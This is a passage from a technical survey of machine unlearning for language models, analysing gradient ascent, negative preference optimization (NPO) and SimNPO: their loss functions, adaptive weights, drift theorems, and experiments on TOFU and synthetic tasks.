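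Even on Forget01, finding the peak takes information that a real user lacks. Measuring forget quality requires the retrained model, and anyone who had that model would have no reason to unlearn. Stopping after a fixed number of steps doesn't work either. Zhang and colleagues found that the right moment to stop depends heavily on the instance and follows no discernible pattern. Jang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for ten passes over eight passages at a time, each set drawn from one type of text, and the results varied widely. For court opinions, the extraction likelihood still averaged 12.1 per cent, over twice the threshold of 5.7, so the model needed more training. For patent backgrounds, it had already reached zero, and the average score on the nine tasks had fallen by 4.5 points.

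A lower learning rate spreads the same path over more steps, which makes it easier to stop at the peak. In Jang and colleagues' tests, however, low rates failed to reach the forgetting threshold within ten passes, and high rates reached it quickly with heavy damage. A user could also watch performance on retained text and stop when it starts to drop. That would limit the damage but wouldn't show whether the model has forgotten enough. Jang and colleagues' stopping rule tests forgetting by comparing the forget set with unseen text, which avoids the need for a retrained model. But it doesn't measure the model's other abilities, so run 4 could pass.

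A deeper problem is that one stopping time has to serve every example in the forget set. Take two examples from the four-token calculation, one starting at 0.90 (step 0) and the other at 0.54 (step 4). Three updates later, the first is at 0.73 and the second is at 0.0004. If the right level for both is 0.2, no number of updates suits both. The user can stop early and leave the first example mostly intact, or continue and drive the second further down while it pushes harder on the shared parameters.

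Jang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by splitting the 128 passages into four chunks of 32 and unlearning one chunk at a time, stopping each when it reached the threshold. The average on the nine tasks hardly fell, although the model had forgotten the same passages that did so much damage when unlearned together. Later chunks took only one or two passes, which they attributed to similarities between the passages. Smaller chunks leave less room for some passages to be unlearned much further than others, which may be part of why the method works. However, unlearning still stops for all 32 passages in a chunk at once, based on their average.

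## Negative preference optimization: a forget loss with a lower bound

Gradient ascent needs an external rule for when to stop, and a single stopping time suits some forget examples badly. To address this, Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO), a loss that weakens the update from each example as that example's likelihood falls. They took the idea from methods for training chat models on human preferences.

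### Deleting the preferred answer

In preference training, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The older procedure trains a separate reward model on these choices and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for KL divergence from the model it started as, the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the reward model is unnecessary. For any reward, the best model under that penalty satisfies a simple equation: the reward of a response $y$ equals $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. A standard model of human choice, the Bradley-Terry model, makes the probability of preferring one response a function of the difference between the two rewards, so the prompt term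 cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, direct preference optimization (DPO). With $R(y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for how far a response's log-likelihood has moved from the reference model's, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta R(y_w)-\beta R(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the winning response, $y_l$ the losing one, and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ the sigmoid function. Zhang and colleagues added the factor $1/\beta$, which does not change the optimum. Gradient descent on this loss raises the likelihood of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, giving more weight to pairs the model ranks wrongly than to pairs it ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

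A forget set has a losing response for every prompt but no winning one. A developer could fill the gap with "I don't know", and Zhang and colleagues tested that, but the resulting models tended to profess ignorance about common-sense questions too. NPO deletes the winner's term instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=-\frac2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta R(y)\big)\Big]=\frac2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{\beta R(y)}\big)\Big]$$

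The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is now the original model, frozen before unlearning. Deleting the winning response is a heuristic, since the probability of preferring one response to another has no meaning when there is only one. Algebraically, the deletion is equivalent to comparing the forget response with an imaginary winning response whose likelihood never changes.

The exponential is always positive, so the logarithm is too, and the loss can never fall below zero. It starts at $(2/\beta)\log 2$, because the model and its reference are identical before unlearning. For $\beta=1$ that is 1.39, so the loss on any one example can fall by at most 1.39. Under gradient ascent, an example that the model has already forgotten can keep lowering the loss without limit.

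### The adaptive weight

Write $p$ for the current model's likelihood of the whole forget response and $r$ for the original model's, so that $R=\log(p/r)$ is the change in log-likelihood since unlearning began. The loss on one example is then $\frac2\beta\log(1+e^{\beta R})$. Its derivative with respect to $R$ is $2e^{\beta R}/(1+e^{\beta R})$, and since $r$ is fixed, the gradient of $R$ is just the gradient of the log-likelihood. So

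$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[W\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad W=\frac{2p^\beta}{p^\beta+r^\beta}$$

Without $W$, this is the gradient of the ascent loss. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) accordingly treats NPO as minimizing a weighted log-likelihood, with the weight recomputed at every step but held constant during differentiation. The factor 2 in the loss makes the weight exactly 1 at the start, so under plain gradient descent the first NPO update is identical to the first gradient-ascent update. After that, the weight depends on how far the likelihood has dropped and on $\beta$:

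| $p/r$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 0.000001 | 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.000002 | practically 0 |

The bottom row is less extreme than it looks because the ratio compares the probabilities of whole responses. If each token in a 20-token answer falls to half its former probability, the ratio is about one in a million. With $\beta=1$ the example then contributes almost nothing, while with $\beta=0.1$ it still has 40 per cent of its full weight. The same weight applies to every token in the response, so NPO also suppresses the predictable words around a fact.

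The invented author's genre from the four-token example shows the brake at work. Take the same starting probabilities and the same learning rate of 2, and multiply each logit update by $W$ with $\beta=1$ and $r=0.9$:

| Step | "historical" under gradient ascent | "historical" under NPO | NPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.728 | 0.735 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.209 | 0.317 | 0.52 |
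| 6 | 0.017 | 0.124 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 0.0004 | 0.063 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.000000003 | 0.024 | 0.05 |

The two methods give nearly the same results for the first three steps. NPO then slows down, but between steps 5 and 6 it still falls below 0.2, the level assumed for a model that had never read about this author. It reaches about 0.001 at step 100 and 0.0001 at step 1,000. The loss includes the original model but no information about the retrained one, so it can't be used to determine the right stopping point. Later critics object to using the original model as the reference.

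NPO helps with the problem of one stopping time for many examples. Under gradient ascent, three updates took one example from 0.90 to 0.73 and another from 0.54 to 0.0004. Under NPO with $\beta=1$, the second example falls only to 0.03, because its weight shrinks as soon as it drops. After seven updates, the two are at 0.06 and 0.01. Both have overshot 0.2, but neither still contributes a large gradient to the shared parameters. However, NPO trains slowly. *UPCORE* (2025) reports that it took many more epochs than other methods to lower its ROUGE score on the forget set.

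### Why NPO becomes gradient ascent as β goes to 0

The table of weights already suggests the limit, since the entries in each row move towards 1 as $\beta$ gets smaller. For a fixed ratio $p/r$, both $p^\beta$ and $r^\beta$ tend to 1, so $W\to 2/(1+1)=1$ and the NPO gradient becomes the gradient-ascent gradient. The loss itself needs one more step. Expanding the logarithm for small $\beta R$ gives

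$$\frac2\beta\log\big(1+e^{\beta R}\big)=\frac2\beta\log2+R+\frac{\beta R^2}{4}+\cdots$$

The first term on the right goes to infinity as $\beta\to0$, but it does not depend on $\theta$, so it does not affect training. Subtracting it leaves $R=\log p-\log r$. Because $\log r$ is also constant, training can change only $\log p$, which is the gradient-ascent loss.

This argument holds the parameters fixed while $\beta$ shrinks. During training, $\beta$ is fixed and the parameters move, and the approximation fails once $|R|$ is comparable to $1/\beta$. At $R=-1/\beta$ the weight is 0.54 for any $\beta$. An NPO run therefore starts out as gradient ascent and begins to slow down when the likelihood has fallen by a factor of about $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 for $\beta=1$ and 22,000 for $\beta=0.1$. With a very small $\beta$, the loss still has a lower bound, but the model may collapse before the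 bound has any effect.

Experiments with language models show the same dependence. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran NPO on the 5 per cent split of TOFU with Llama-2-7B for about 60 steps. The average weight fell quickly from 1 towards 0. At each step, they also took the dot product of the method's gradient and the gradient of the loss on other data, which estimates how much one update changes performance on that data. These estimated changes were smaller and faded sooner with a larger $\beta$.

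### Bounded loss and convergence are different things

A bounded loss does not guarantee that training converges.

A **loss bounded below** can't go under some fixed number, whatever the parameters. That number is zero for NPO, but the loss that gradient ascent minimizes can fall without limit.

A **vanishing gradient** shrinks toward zero as the example becomes unlikely. NPO's gradient vanishes whenever the gradient of the log-likelihood stays bounded, because the factor $W$ that multiplies it goes to zero. When the logits are free parameters, the log-likelihood gradient is always bounded, since none of its entries exceeds 1 in size for a single token. In a deep network, growing weights could in principle offset part of the decrease in $W$. Gradient ascent has no such factor, and in Garg and colleagues' GradDiff runs the gradient norms passed 100 and kept growing.

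A **finite minimizer** is a setting of finite parameter values at which the loss reaches its minimum. NPO on its own generally has none. A softmax with finite logits gives every response some positive probability, so the loss is always above zero. If the model is flexible enough to push down all the forget responses together, it can always lower the loss a little more. Similarly, $e^{u}$ approaches zero as $u$ goes to minus infinity but never reaches it.

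**Bounded parameters** stay within a fixed distance of their starting values, however long training lasts. A vanishing gradient does not ensure this. Steps of size 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink toward zero, but their sum grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. NPO's updates shrink at about this rate, so the model's parameters continue to drift.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) studies a similar case in ordinary classification, logistic regression on linearly separable data. The logistic loss goes to zero while the weight vector's length goes to infinity, but its direction converges. NPO's loss on one example is the same logistic function, applied to $R$. The result about direction may not carry over to language-model unlearning, because $R$ is not a linear function of the parameters. The paper also notes that adaptive optimizers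 such as Adam change the result about direction.

Even a finite minimizer may be a very bad model. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) analyses logistic regression with descent on the retain set, ascent on the forget set, and a ridge penalty that discourages large weights. In this analysis, training converges to a finite point. But under a condition on the relative sizes of the two sets, the distance between that point and the solution for the retain set alone goes to infinity as the ridge penalty goes to zero.

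Garg and colleagues use a sine function to bound the parameters directly and leave the forget loss unchanged. With this bound, GradDiff's gradient norms stayed between 10 and 100 and levelled off at around 300 iterations.

### Linear against logarithmic drift

Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 2 puts a rate on NPO's drift and compares it with that of gradient ascent. The model is two-class logistic regression, in which the probability of label 1 is $\sigma(\langle x,\theta\rangle)$, where $\langle x,\theta\rangle$ is the inner product of the input and the weights. Training runs plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ on $n$ forget examples and nothing else. The theorem makes these assumptions:

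- There are at least as many parameters as forget examples, and the matrix $XX^\top$ of inner products between the inputs is invertible.
- The inputs' lengths lie between two positive constants, and the initial weights are bounded.
- The inputs are nearly orthogonal: no two of them have an inner product larger in size than $C_0/n$, for some constant $C_0$.
- For the NPO result, the step size is at most 1.

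After $t$ steps, the distance from the original parameters then obeys

$$\lVert\theta_{\text{GA}}^{(t)}-\theta_{\text{init}}\rVert_{X^\top X}\;\asymp\;\frac{\eta t}{\sqrt n},\qquad
\lVert\theta_{\text{NPO}}^{(t)}-\theta_{\text{init}}\rVert_{X^\top X}\;\asymp\;\sqrt n\,\log\!\Big(1+\frac{C\eta t}{n}\Big)$$

The sign $\asymp$ means that the theorem gives upper and lower bounds of this form, with constants that do not depend on $t$. The lower bounds prove that NPO drifts without limit in this setting. The title of the supporting lemma in the appendix describes this drift with the phrase "converges to infinity".

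The norm $\lVert v\rVert_{X^\top X}$ equals the ordinary length of $Xv$, the vector of inner products between $v$ and each forget input. It therefore measures how far the logits of the forget examples have moved, but does not measure anything on the retain set.

Near-orthogonality makes the proof work by letting each example evolve almost alone. An update on one input hardly changes the logit of another, and the problem splits into $n$ separate one-dimensional ones. Under gradient ascent, the logit of a forgotten example moves by a nearly constant amount per step, which gives linear growth. Under NPO, the same movement is multiplied by a weight proportional to $e^{-\beta b}$, where $b$ is the distance the logit has already moved. In continuous time this is the equation

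$$\frac{db}{dt}=c\,e^{-\beta b},\qquad b(0)=0,\qquad\text{with solution}\qquad b(t)=\frac1\beta\log(1+\beta c\,t)$$

The proof then traps the discrete updates between two such curves.

"Exponentially slower", Zhang and colleagues' phrase for the comparison, depends heavily on $\beta$, which appears in front of the logarithm as $1/\beta$. Suppose gradient ascent lowers an example's log-likelihood by exactly 1 per step. Applying the full NPO weight to that same push, the time needed for a total fall of $m$ is

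$$t=\frac m2+\frac{e^{\beta m}-1}{2\beta}$$

For a fall of 10, gradient ascent takes 10 steps, while NPO takes about 11,000 with $\beta=1$ and about 14 with $\beta=0.1$. The gap at $\beta=0.1$ widens later, since a fall of 50 takes NPO about 760 steps. The theorem guarantees a large difference eventually, but whether a short run reaches it depends on $\beta$ and how fast the likelihoods fall.

In a later paper, *IMU*, Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025) also study logistic regression but do not require near-orthogonal inputs. Under these looser assumptions their results are weaker. They obtain only upper bounds, which contain a factor of $t$ for both methods and an extra factor for NPO's weights. They call these bounds coarse and say they do not intend the result to rank the methods by speed.

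### What separates the theorem from a transformer

Near-orthogonality is the hardest assumption to defend for language. TOFU's answers about different authors share sentence patterns and subject matter, so the internal representations that predict their next words are likely to overlap a good deal. The condition also permits ten times less overlap when the forget set is ten times larger. A transformer's internal representations change during training, unlike the fixed inputs in logistic regression, so one update can alter how much two examples interact in the next.

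The optimizer is different too. AdamW rescales its updates, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant has almost no effect, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If every weight $W$ shrank slowly by the same factor, AdamW would largely cancel the reduction. It probably cannot do so fully in a run of 60 steps, because with the usual settings its running estimate of gradient size averages over about a thousand steps and still reflects the larger gradients from the start. The theorem's slowdown is less certain in a longer run, or in one where the weights shrink gradually.

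There is also a step missing between slow drift and preserved ability. *Graph Unlearning Meets Influence-aware Negative Preference Optimization* (2025) tries to supply it with a first-order approximation. One NPO update changes the loss on retained data by about

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_r\approx-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_r^\top\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}$$

and the paper concludes that the change is proportional to the length of the NPO gradient, so a smaller gradient means slower damage. The proportionality holds only if the retain gradient keeps its length and the angle between the two gradients stays the same. Otherwise the length of the NPO gradient only limits how large the change can be. The argument is a reasonable guide to a single step, but it says little about accumulated damage over a run.

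Even if the argument holds, slower damage does not imply less damage for the same amount of forgetting. If $W$ were equal for all examples at every step, NPO would follow essentially the same path as gradient ascent, only more slowly. A user could get the same model by running gradient ascent with a falling learning rate. NPO has to change the path to reach a better balance between forgetting and utility. It can do this by giving examples different weights or by letting a retain loss gain influence as the forget term fades.

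Wang and colleagues found some evidence for the first of these on TOFU. NPO tended to give larger weights to examples whose updates had almost no effect on other data. Those examples also contributed less to forgetting, so NPO protected other data partly by unlearning less. The weighting was also far from ideal, since some examples that could have been forgotten with little harm to other data received small weights, and many with weights between 0.4 and 0.6 did considerable harm.

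### A synthetic test with a known answer

Zhang and colleagues also ran NPO on their synthetic two-class task, where retraining takes little compute, so a model retrained without the forget set can serve as the correct answer. Each input is a vector of 16 numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The 200 forget examples and 1,000 retain examples follow opposite labelling rules, with label 1 more common in the forget set and label 0 more common in the retain set. In one version of the task, the two sets also have different average inputs, and in the other, their inputs come from the same distribution.

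The model is a random-feature model, which passes each input through a fixed random layer with 128 outputs and learns only the 128 weights that combine them. It sits between logistic regression and a neural network because its features are nonlinear but never change. Zhang and colleagues trained the original and retrained models for 20,000 steps each, then ran every unlearning method for 2,000 steps. They measured the KL divergence from the retrained model's predictions, ideally zero, on both the forget examples (forget distance) and the retained examples (retain distance).

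In the version with different average inputs, the original model has a forget distance of 1.70 and a retain distance of 0.02. Both NPO and gradient ascent bring the forget distance below 0.005 within 1,200 steps. The retain distance keeps climbing under gradient ascent, even with a retain loss, but rises slowly and then levels off under NPO with a retain loss. As $\beta$ gets smaller, NPO's path through the two distances approaches that of gradient ascent, as expected from the limit.

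NPO did not benefit from a lower learning rate in this comparison. Zhang and colleagues chose the rates by grid search, and NPO's was ten times that of gradient ascent in this version and 500 times in the other. Gradient ascent needed the lower rates to remain stable for 2,000 steps. However, the same search gave NPO a $\beta$ of 1 in one version and 10 in the other, so a user could not have kept the same value for both problems.

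A levelling curve is weak evidence that the parameters have stopped moving. Under logarithmic drift with $\beta=1$, a forget example's logit moves by only about 0.7 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, which could easily pass for a plateau. NPO's lower bound doesn't by itself make the parameters converge, but there is better reason to expect convergence when a retain loss is present. If the retained labels are noisy enough that no direction in parameter space fits all of them, the retain loss goes to infinity as the parameters do. NPO's loss can't fall below zero, so the sum of the two losses must have a finite minimizer. The ascent loss can fall without limit, so its sum with the retain loss may have none. This argument is less reassuring for a large language model, which can fit its retain set almost perfectly.

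DPO with a retain loss, which used random labels as the preferred answers, levelled off in much the same way. The synthetic test therefore supports the weighted form that DPO and NPO share more than it supports dropping the preferred answer.

Without retained data, damage to the model can continue long after forgetting appears complete. Fan, Liang and colleagues used NPO to make an image classifier trained on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset forget one class, using only that class's images. Accuracy on the forgotten class quickly fell to about 2.4 per cent and stayed there, while accuracy on test images declined steadily from 92.0 to 85.9 per cent. Averaged over all ten choices of class, test accuracy fell from 94.4 per cent before unlearning to 85.8 per cent with NPO and 72.4 per cent with gradient ascent. These numbers come from a paper that proposes a competing method, but they fit the theory.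 The stable accuracy on the forgotten class shows only that the model rarely ranked that label first, and the probability it assigned to the label could still have been falling.

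## Reference-model bias and the SimNPO variant

NPO weakens the update on a forget example according to how far the example's likelihood has fallen since unlearning began, but the fall needed differs between examples. The likelihood of a sentence that the original model memorized must fall a long way to match its likelihood under the retrained model, which never saw it, while the likelihood of a sentence that the original model barely learned may already match. Fan, Liu and colleagues call this mismatch **reference-model bias** in *Simplicity Prevails*, and their variant of NPO, SimNPO, removes the original model from the loss.

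### Two charges and two experiments

Fan and colleagues argue that NPO keeps lowering the likelihood of easy examples, which is already close to where unlearning should leave it, and doesn't lower the likelihood of hard examples enough. They also argue that the adaptive weight takes effect too late. Unlearning starts from a copy of the original model, so in the first epoch most weights are close to 1 and NPO behaves much like gradient ascent. Much of the damage to the model's general abilities could happen before the weights drop. In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2025, they write only that the bias "could cause" these two effects.

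Their evidence for the first criticism comes from two experiments on TOFU's Forget05 split with Llama-2-7B-chat. In the first, they sorted the forget answers by length, and NPO reached a forget quality of 0.58 on the shorter half and 0.81 on the longer half. In the second, they controlled memorization directly by dividing the 200 question-answer pairs into two equal halves and fine-tuning the model on the retained authors plus the first half only, so the model memorized that half but not the other. They then unlearned both halves together.

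| Measure | Before unlearning | After NPO | After SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality, memorized half | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Forget quality, unmemorized half | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Model utility | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Forget quality is a p-value, which makes some of these differences look larger than they are. With 100 questions in each half, the standard approximation for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives

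$$p\approx 2\big(e^{-100D^2}-e^{-400D^2}\big)$$

where $D$ is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of truth ratios. A forget quality of 0.58 corresponds to a gap of 0.11, and 0.81 to a gap of 0.09. The difference between short and long answers therefore comes down to two questions in a hundred, and both halves pass the 0.05 threshold easily. It is weak evidence for any claim about length. It also fits badly with the idea that NPO pushes long answers too far, since over-forgetting would lower their forget quality, and theirs is the higher of the two.

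On the unmemorized half, the same conversion turns NPO's 0.47 and SimNPO's 0.70 into gaps of 0.12 and 0.10, so the two methods did about equally well there. They differ substantially on the memorized half, where NPO's score of 0.00, after rounding, implies a gap of about 0.25 or more, compared with 0.10 for SimNPO. The p-value doesn't show whether NPO forgot too little or too much relative to the retrained model. Fan and colleagues interpret the failure as under-forgetting, which is plausible for data that the model had memorized.

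The original model fails the test on the unmemorized half with a starting score of 0.01, which is odd because neither it nor the retrained model trained on that half, so their truth ratios should be similar. Perhaps questions about the same author ended up in both halves, and the model learned something about the unmemorized half from the memorized one. If so, the experiment compares strong with weak memorization, and the weakly memorized half still needed some unlearning.

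A further experiment suggests that NPO has trouble with short answers. Fan and colleagues took models that had unlearned Forget05 and fine-tuned them again on a fifth of the forget set to see how much forgotten material returned. NPO's forget quality dropped more when that fifth consisted of the shortest answers than when it was a random sample. SimNPO held up about equally well in both cases.

### Testing the explanation

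Fan and colleagues attribute the failure on memorized data to NPO's weight, $W=2p^\beta/(p^\beta+r^\beta)$, where $p$ is the current model's likelihood of the response and $r$ is the original model's. Memorized data has a high $r$, and $r$ is in the denominator, so they conclude that it gets a smaller weight and is unlearned less.

This holds only if $p$ is the same across the examples, and at the start it is not. Every example begins with $p=r$, so every weight equals 1, however well the original model had memorized the text. Suppose $\beta=1$ and two responses have original likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.08. When both likelihoods have halved, both weights are 0.67. If both likelihoods instead fall to 0.04, the better-memorized response has the smaller weight, 0.10 compared with 0.67, but its likelihood has then fallen to a twentieth of its original value and the other's only to half.

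A sounder version of the argument starts from how far each response's likelihood must fall. A memorized response's likelihood must fall further, but NPO's weight shrinks as the likelihood falls, so NPO slows down on the response that has furthest to go. A response that the model never learned should hardly change, yet it starts with the full weight of 1.

The push of $1-p_y$ on each target token, which NPO shares with gradient ascent, probably adds to the imbalance, because it is small for tokens to which the model gives high probability. On Forget05, the length-corrected probability of the forget answers averages about 0.99 under the original model and about 0.15 under the retrained model. If these were the probabilities of typical tokens in the memorized and unmemorized halves, the pushes would be 0.01 and 0.85. With equal weights, the unmemorized half would then dominate the first update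 by a factor of 85. The memorized half would be nearly untouched while the shared parameters moved, which would help to explain why NPO lost so much utility and still failed on that half. The calculation is rough, because an average hides large differences between the tokens of one answer. But it attributes part of the imbalance to the logarithm, which also affects gradient ascent, even though gradient ascent has no reference model.

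The second criticism is true by construction for the first update. How long it stays true depends on $\beta$, because the weight gets near one half only when the log-likelihood of the response has dropped by about $1/\beta$. Fan and colleagues searched values of $\beta$ between 0.05 and 0.2 for TOFU, so the required drop is roughly 5 to 20. A larger $\beta$ would shorten the phase that resembles gradient ascent, without any change to the reference model. In their runs, the learning rate also rises from zero during the first epoch. This keeps the model close to its starting point and the weights close to 1, but it also limits the harm that those early updates can do. They found that NPO lost more utility than SimNPO in the early epochs on Forget05, but the two methods differ in several other respects, so this result doesn't show that the weight was the cause.

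### From NPO's loss to SimNPO's

The obvious way to remove the original model is to set $r=0$ in the weight. That leaves the constant $2p^\beta/p^\beta=2$, which is gradient ascent with a doubled step, so the brake is gone. Fan and colleagues instead borrowed a different reward from SimPO (simple preference optimization), a method for training chat models that works like DPO but needs no reference model. DPO and NPO score a response by $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. SimPO scores it by the average log-probability of its tokens, $(\beta/|y|)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Putting this reward into the NPO loss gives

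$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[-\frac2\beta\log\sigma\Big(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\Big)\Big]$$

The margin $\gamma\ge0$ also comes from SimPO. The gradient is easier to read in terms of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, $q=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$. Since $\log\sigma(-u)=-\log(1+e^u)$, the loss on one example is

$$\frac2\beta\log\big(1+e^{\gamma}q^{\beta}\big)$$

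Its derivative with respect to $\log q$ is $2e^\gamma q^\beta/(1+e^\gamma q^\beta)$, and the gradient of $\log q$ is the gradient of the log-likelihood divided by $|y|$. Therefore

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[W'\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad W'=\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2e^{\gamma}q^{\beta}}{1+e^{\gamma}q^{\beta}}$$

Like NPO's loss, this one can't fall below zero and generally has no finite minimizer. As $\beta$ goes to 0 with $\gamma=0$, the fraction goes to 1, and the update becomes gradient ascent with each response weighted by $1/|y|$.

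*LACUNA* (2026), which uses SimNPO as one of its methods, describes NPO's weight as depending on the ratio of current to original likelihood, and SimNPO's as depending on the current model's absolute likelihood. The formula also shows that "reference-free" is slightly misleading. With $\gamma=0$, SimNPO is equivalent to NPO with a reference model that gives every token a probability of 1 and with log-likelihoods averaged instead of summed. On memorized TOFU answers, the original model already gives each token a probability of about 0.99, so replacing it with a constant changes almost nothing for this text, and SimNPO differs from NPO mainly in how it treats length.

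The change matters a good deal on text that the original model doesn't know. At $\beta=2.5$, which lies within Fan and colleagues' search range for Forget05, an answer with $q=0.99$ gets a relative weight of 0.99, and one of the same length with $q=0.15$ gets 0.017. The factor $1/|y|$ cancels because the lengths are equal. Multiplying these weights by the pushes of 0.01 and 0.85 from the earlier calculation gives 0.0099 and 0.0147. The unmemorized answer's update is still larger, but by a factor of 1.5 instead of 85. This is a more convincing explanation of SimNPO's even 0.70 on both halves than the argument from the denominator.

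An absolute scale is also unreliable for forget answers that consist largely of predictable words, because a model that never read them would still give them a high probability. If the retrained model's $q$ for such an answer is 0.8, SimNPO with $\beta=2.5$ still applies 73 per cent of its full weight when the model being unlearned reaches that value, and pushes the answer's probability well below the target. The constant 1 gives no more information about the retrained model than the original model's likelihood does.

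The margin $\gamma$ multiplies $q^\beta$ by $e^\gamma$, so the relative weight falls later as $q$ shrinks. With $\beta=2.5$ and $q=0.15$, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 2 increases the weight from 0.017 to 0.12. Fan and colleagues varied $\beta$ and $\gamma$ on Forget05. Forget quality fell towards zero when $\beta$ was too small or $\gamma$ too large, and at any fixed $\beta$ a larger margin reduced utility. They chose $\gamma=0$ as the default.

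### How length changes the weight

NPO's weight depends on the change in a response's log-likelihood, summed over its tokens. Suppose unlearning lowers every token's log-probability by 0.1 nats, leaving each token with about 90 per cent of its former probability. For a 40-token answer, the total fall is 4 nats, and with $\beta=0.1$ the weight is $2e^{-0.4}/(1+e^{-0.4})$, or 0.80. For a 2,048-token passage, the total fall is 204.8 nats, and the weight is $2e^{-20.48}/(1+e^{-20.48})$, or about $2.55\times10^{-9}$. The SimNPO weights in the table below assume $\beta=2.5$, $\gamma=0$ and a starting probability of 0.99 per token.

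| Tokens in response | Total fall in log-likelihood | NPO weight | SimNPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.0216 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.24 | 0.0043 |
| 2,048 | 204.8 | 0.00000000255 | 0.00042 |

NPO would in effect have stopped unlearning the long passage while the model could still recite it, because a token whose probability has fallen from 0.99 to 0.90 still ranks first. SimNPO's weights are all $0.86/|y|$. Each weight multiplies the gradient of a sum over $|y|$ tokens, so the product is an average, and a long response affects the parameters about as much as a short one. Each token in the long passage has only a fiftieth of the weight of a token in the short answer.

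The NPO column applies to software that sums log-probabilities over tokens, as the formula requires. If a program instead averages the loss over tokens before applying the sigmoid, every row gets a weight of 0.995 at $\beta=0.1$, so NPO barely reduces the gradient at this stage. Results for NPO on long passages therefore depend on whether the program sums or averages, which isn't clear from the method's name.

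Length also explains why the two methods use such different values of $\beta$. In NPO, the exponent is $\beta$ times the change in the whole response's log-probability, or $\beta|y|$ times the average change per token. For a 40-token answer, a given per-token drop therefore has the same effect in NPO with $\beta=0.1$ as in SimNPO with $\beta=4$. SimNPO with $\beta=2.5$ dampens updates on such an answer less than NPO with $\beta=0.1$ does.

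Fan and colleagues also estimate how length affects the speed of unlearning. They treat the average log-probability per token as if it were a single parameter that the updates move directly, and they ignore the reference model. Under NPO, the number of steps needed to bring the per-token probability down from 1 to $\epsilon$ is then proportional to

$$\frac{(1/\epsilon)^{\beta|y|}-1}{\beta|y|^2}$$

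If $\beta|y|$ is small, the number of steps is close to $\log(1/\epsilon)/|y|$, so longer responses take fewer steps. Under SimNPO, the number of steps does not depend on length. They conclude that NPO unlearns long responses faster and can't bring short and long responses to the same level of unlearning at the same time.

The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, the full expression decreases with length up to about 23 tokens, then rises. An 80-token answer takes about four times as many steps as a 40-token one, and a 200-token answer about 2,800 times as many. For the values of $\beta$ that Fan and colleagues searched, the turning point lies between roughly 12 and 46 tokens, well within the range of a one- or two-sentence answer. NPO does treat lengths unequally, but whether it disadvantages long or short answers depends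 on $\beta$.

On Forget05, SimNPO gave larger weights to short answers during the first two epochs, and its weights became more uniform later. NPO's weights started out nearly uniform and spread as training went on. The KL divergence from the original model grew at a similar, roughly logarithmic rate under both methods, so SimNPO's length averaging does not stop the drift that Zhang and colleagues proved for NPO in a simpler model.

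### Separating length from memorization

Fan and colleagues built an artificial language of ten symbols so that they could vary length and memorization independently. They generated its sequences with Markov chains, in which the next symbol is random and depends only on the current one. Retained sequences move mostly among symbols 1 to 3, the first type of forget sequence among 4 to 6, and the second among 7 to 9. A sequence jumps to a symbol outside its group with probability 0.2. They used 10,000 retained sequences, 5,000 forget sequences of each type, and a small GPT-2 model with four layers.

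Because the true transition probabilities are known, the researchers can measure the KL divergence between them and the model's predictions. This divergence should stay low on retained sequences. On forget sequences, the researchers call it "forget quality", which is a different measure from TOFU's p-value. It rises as the model forgets, and the target is the retrained model's score. Each method ran for 50 updates on forget sequences, in batches of four.

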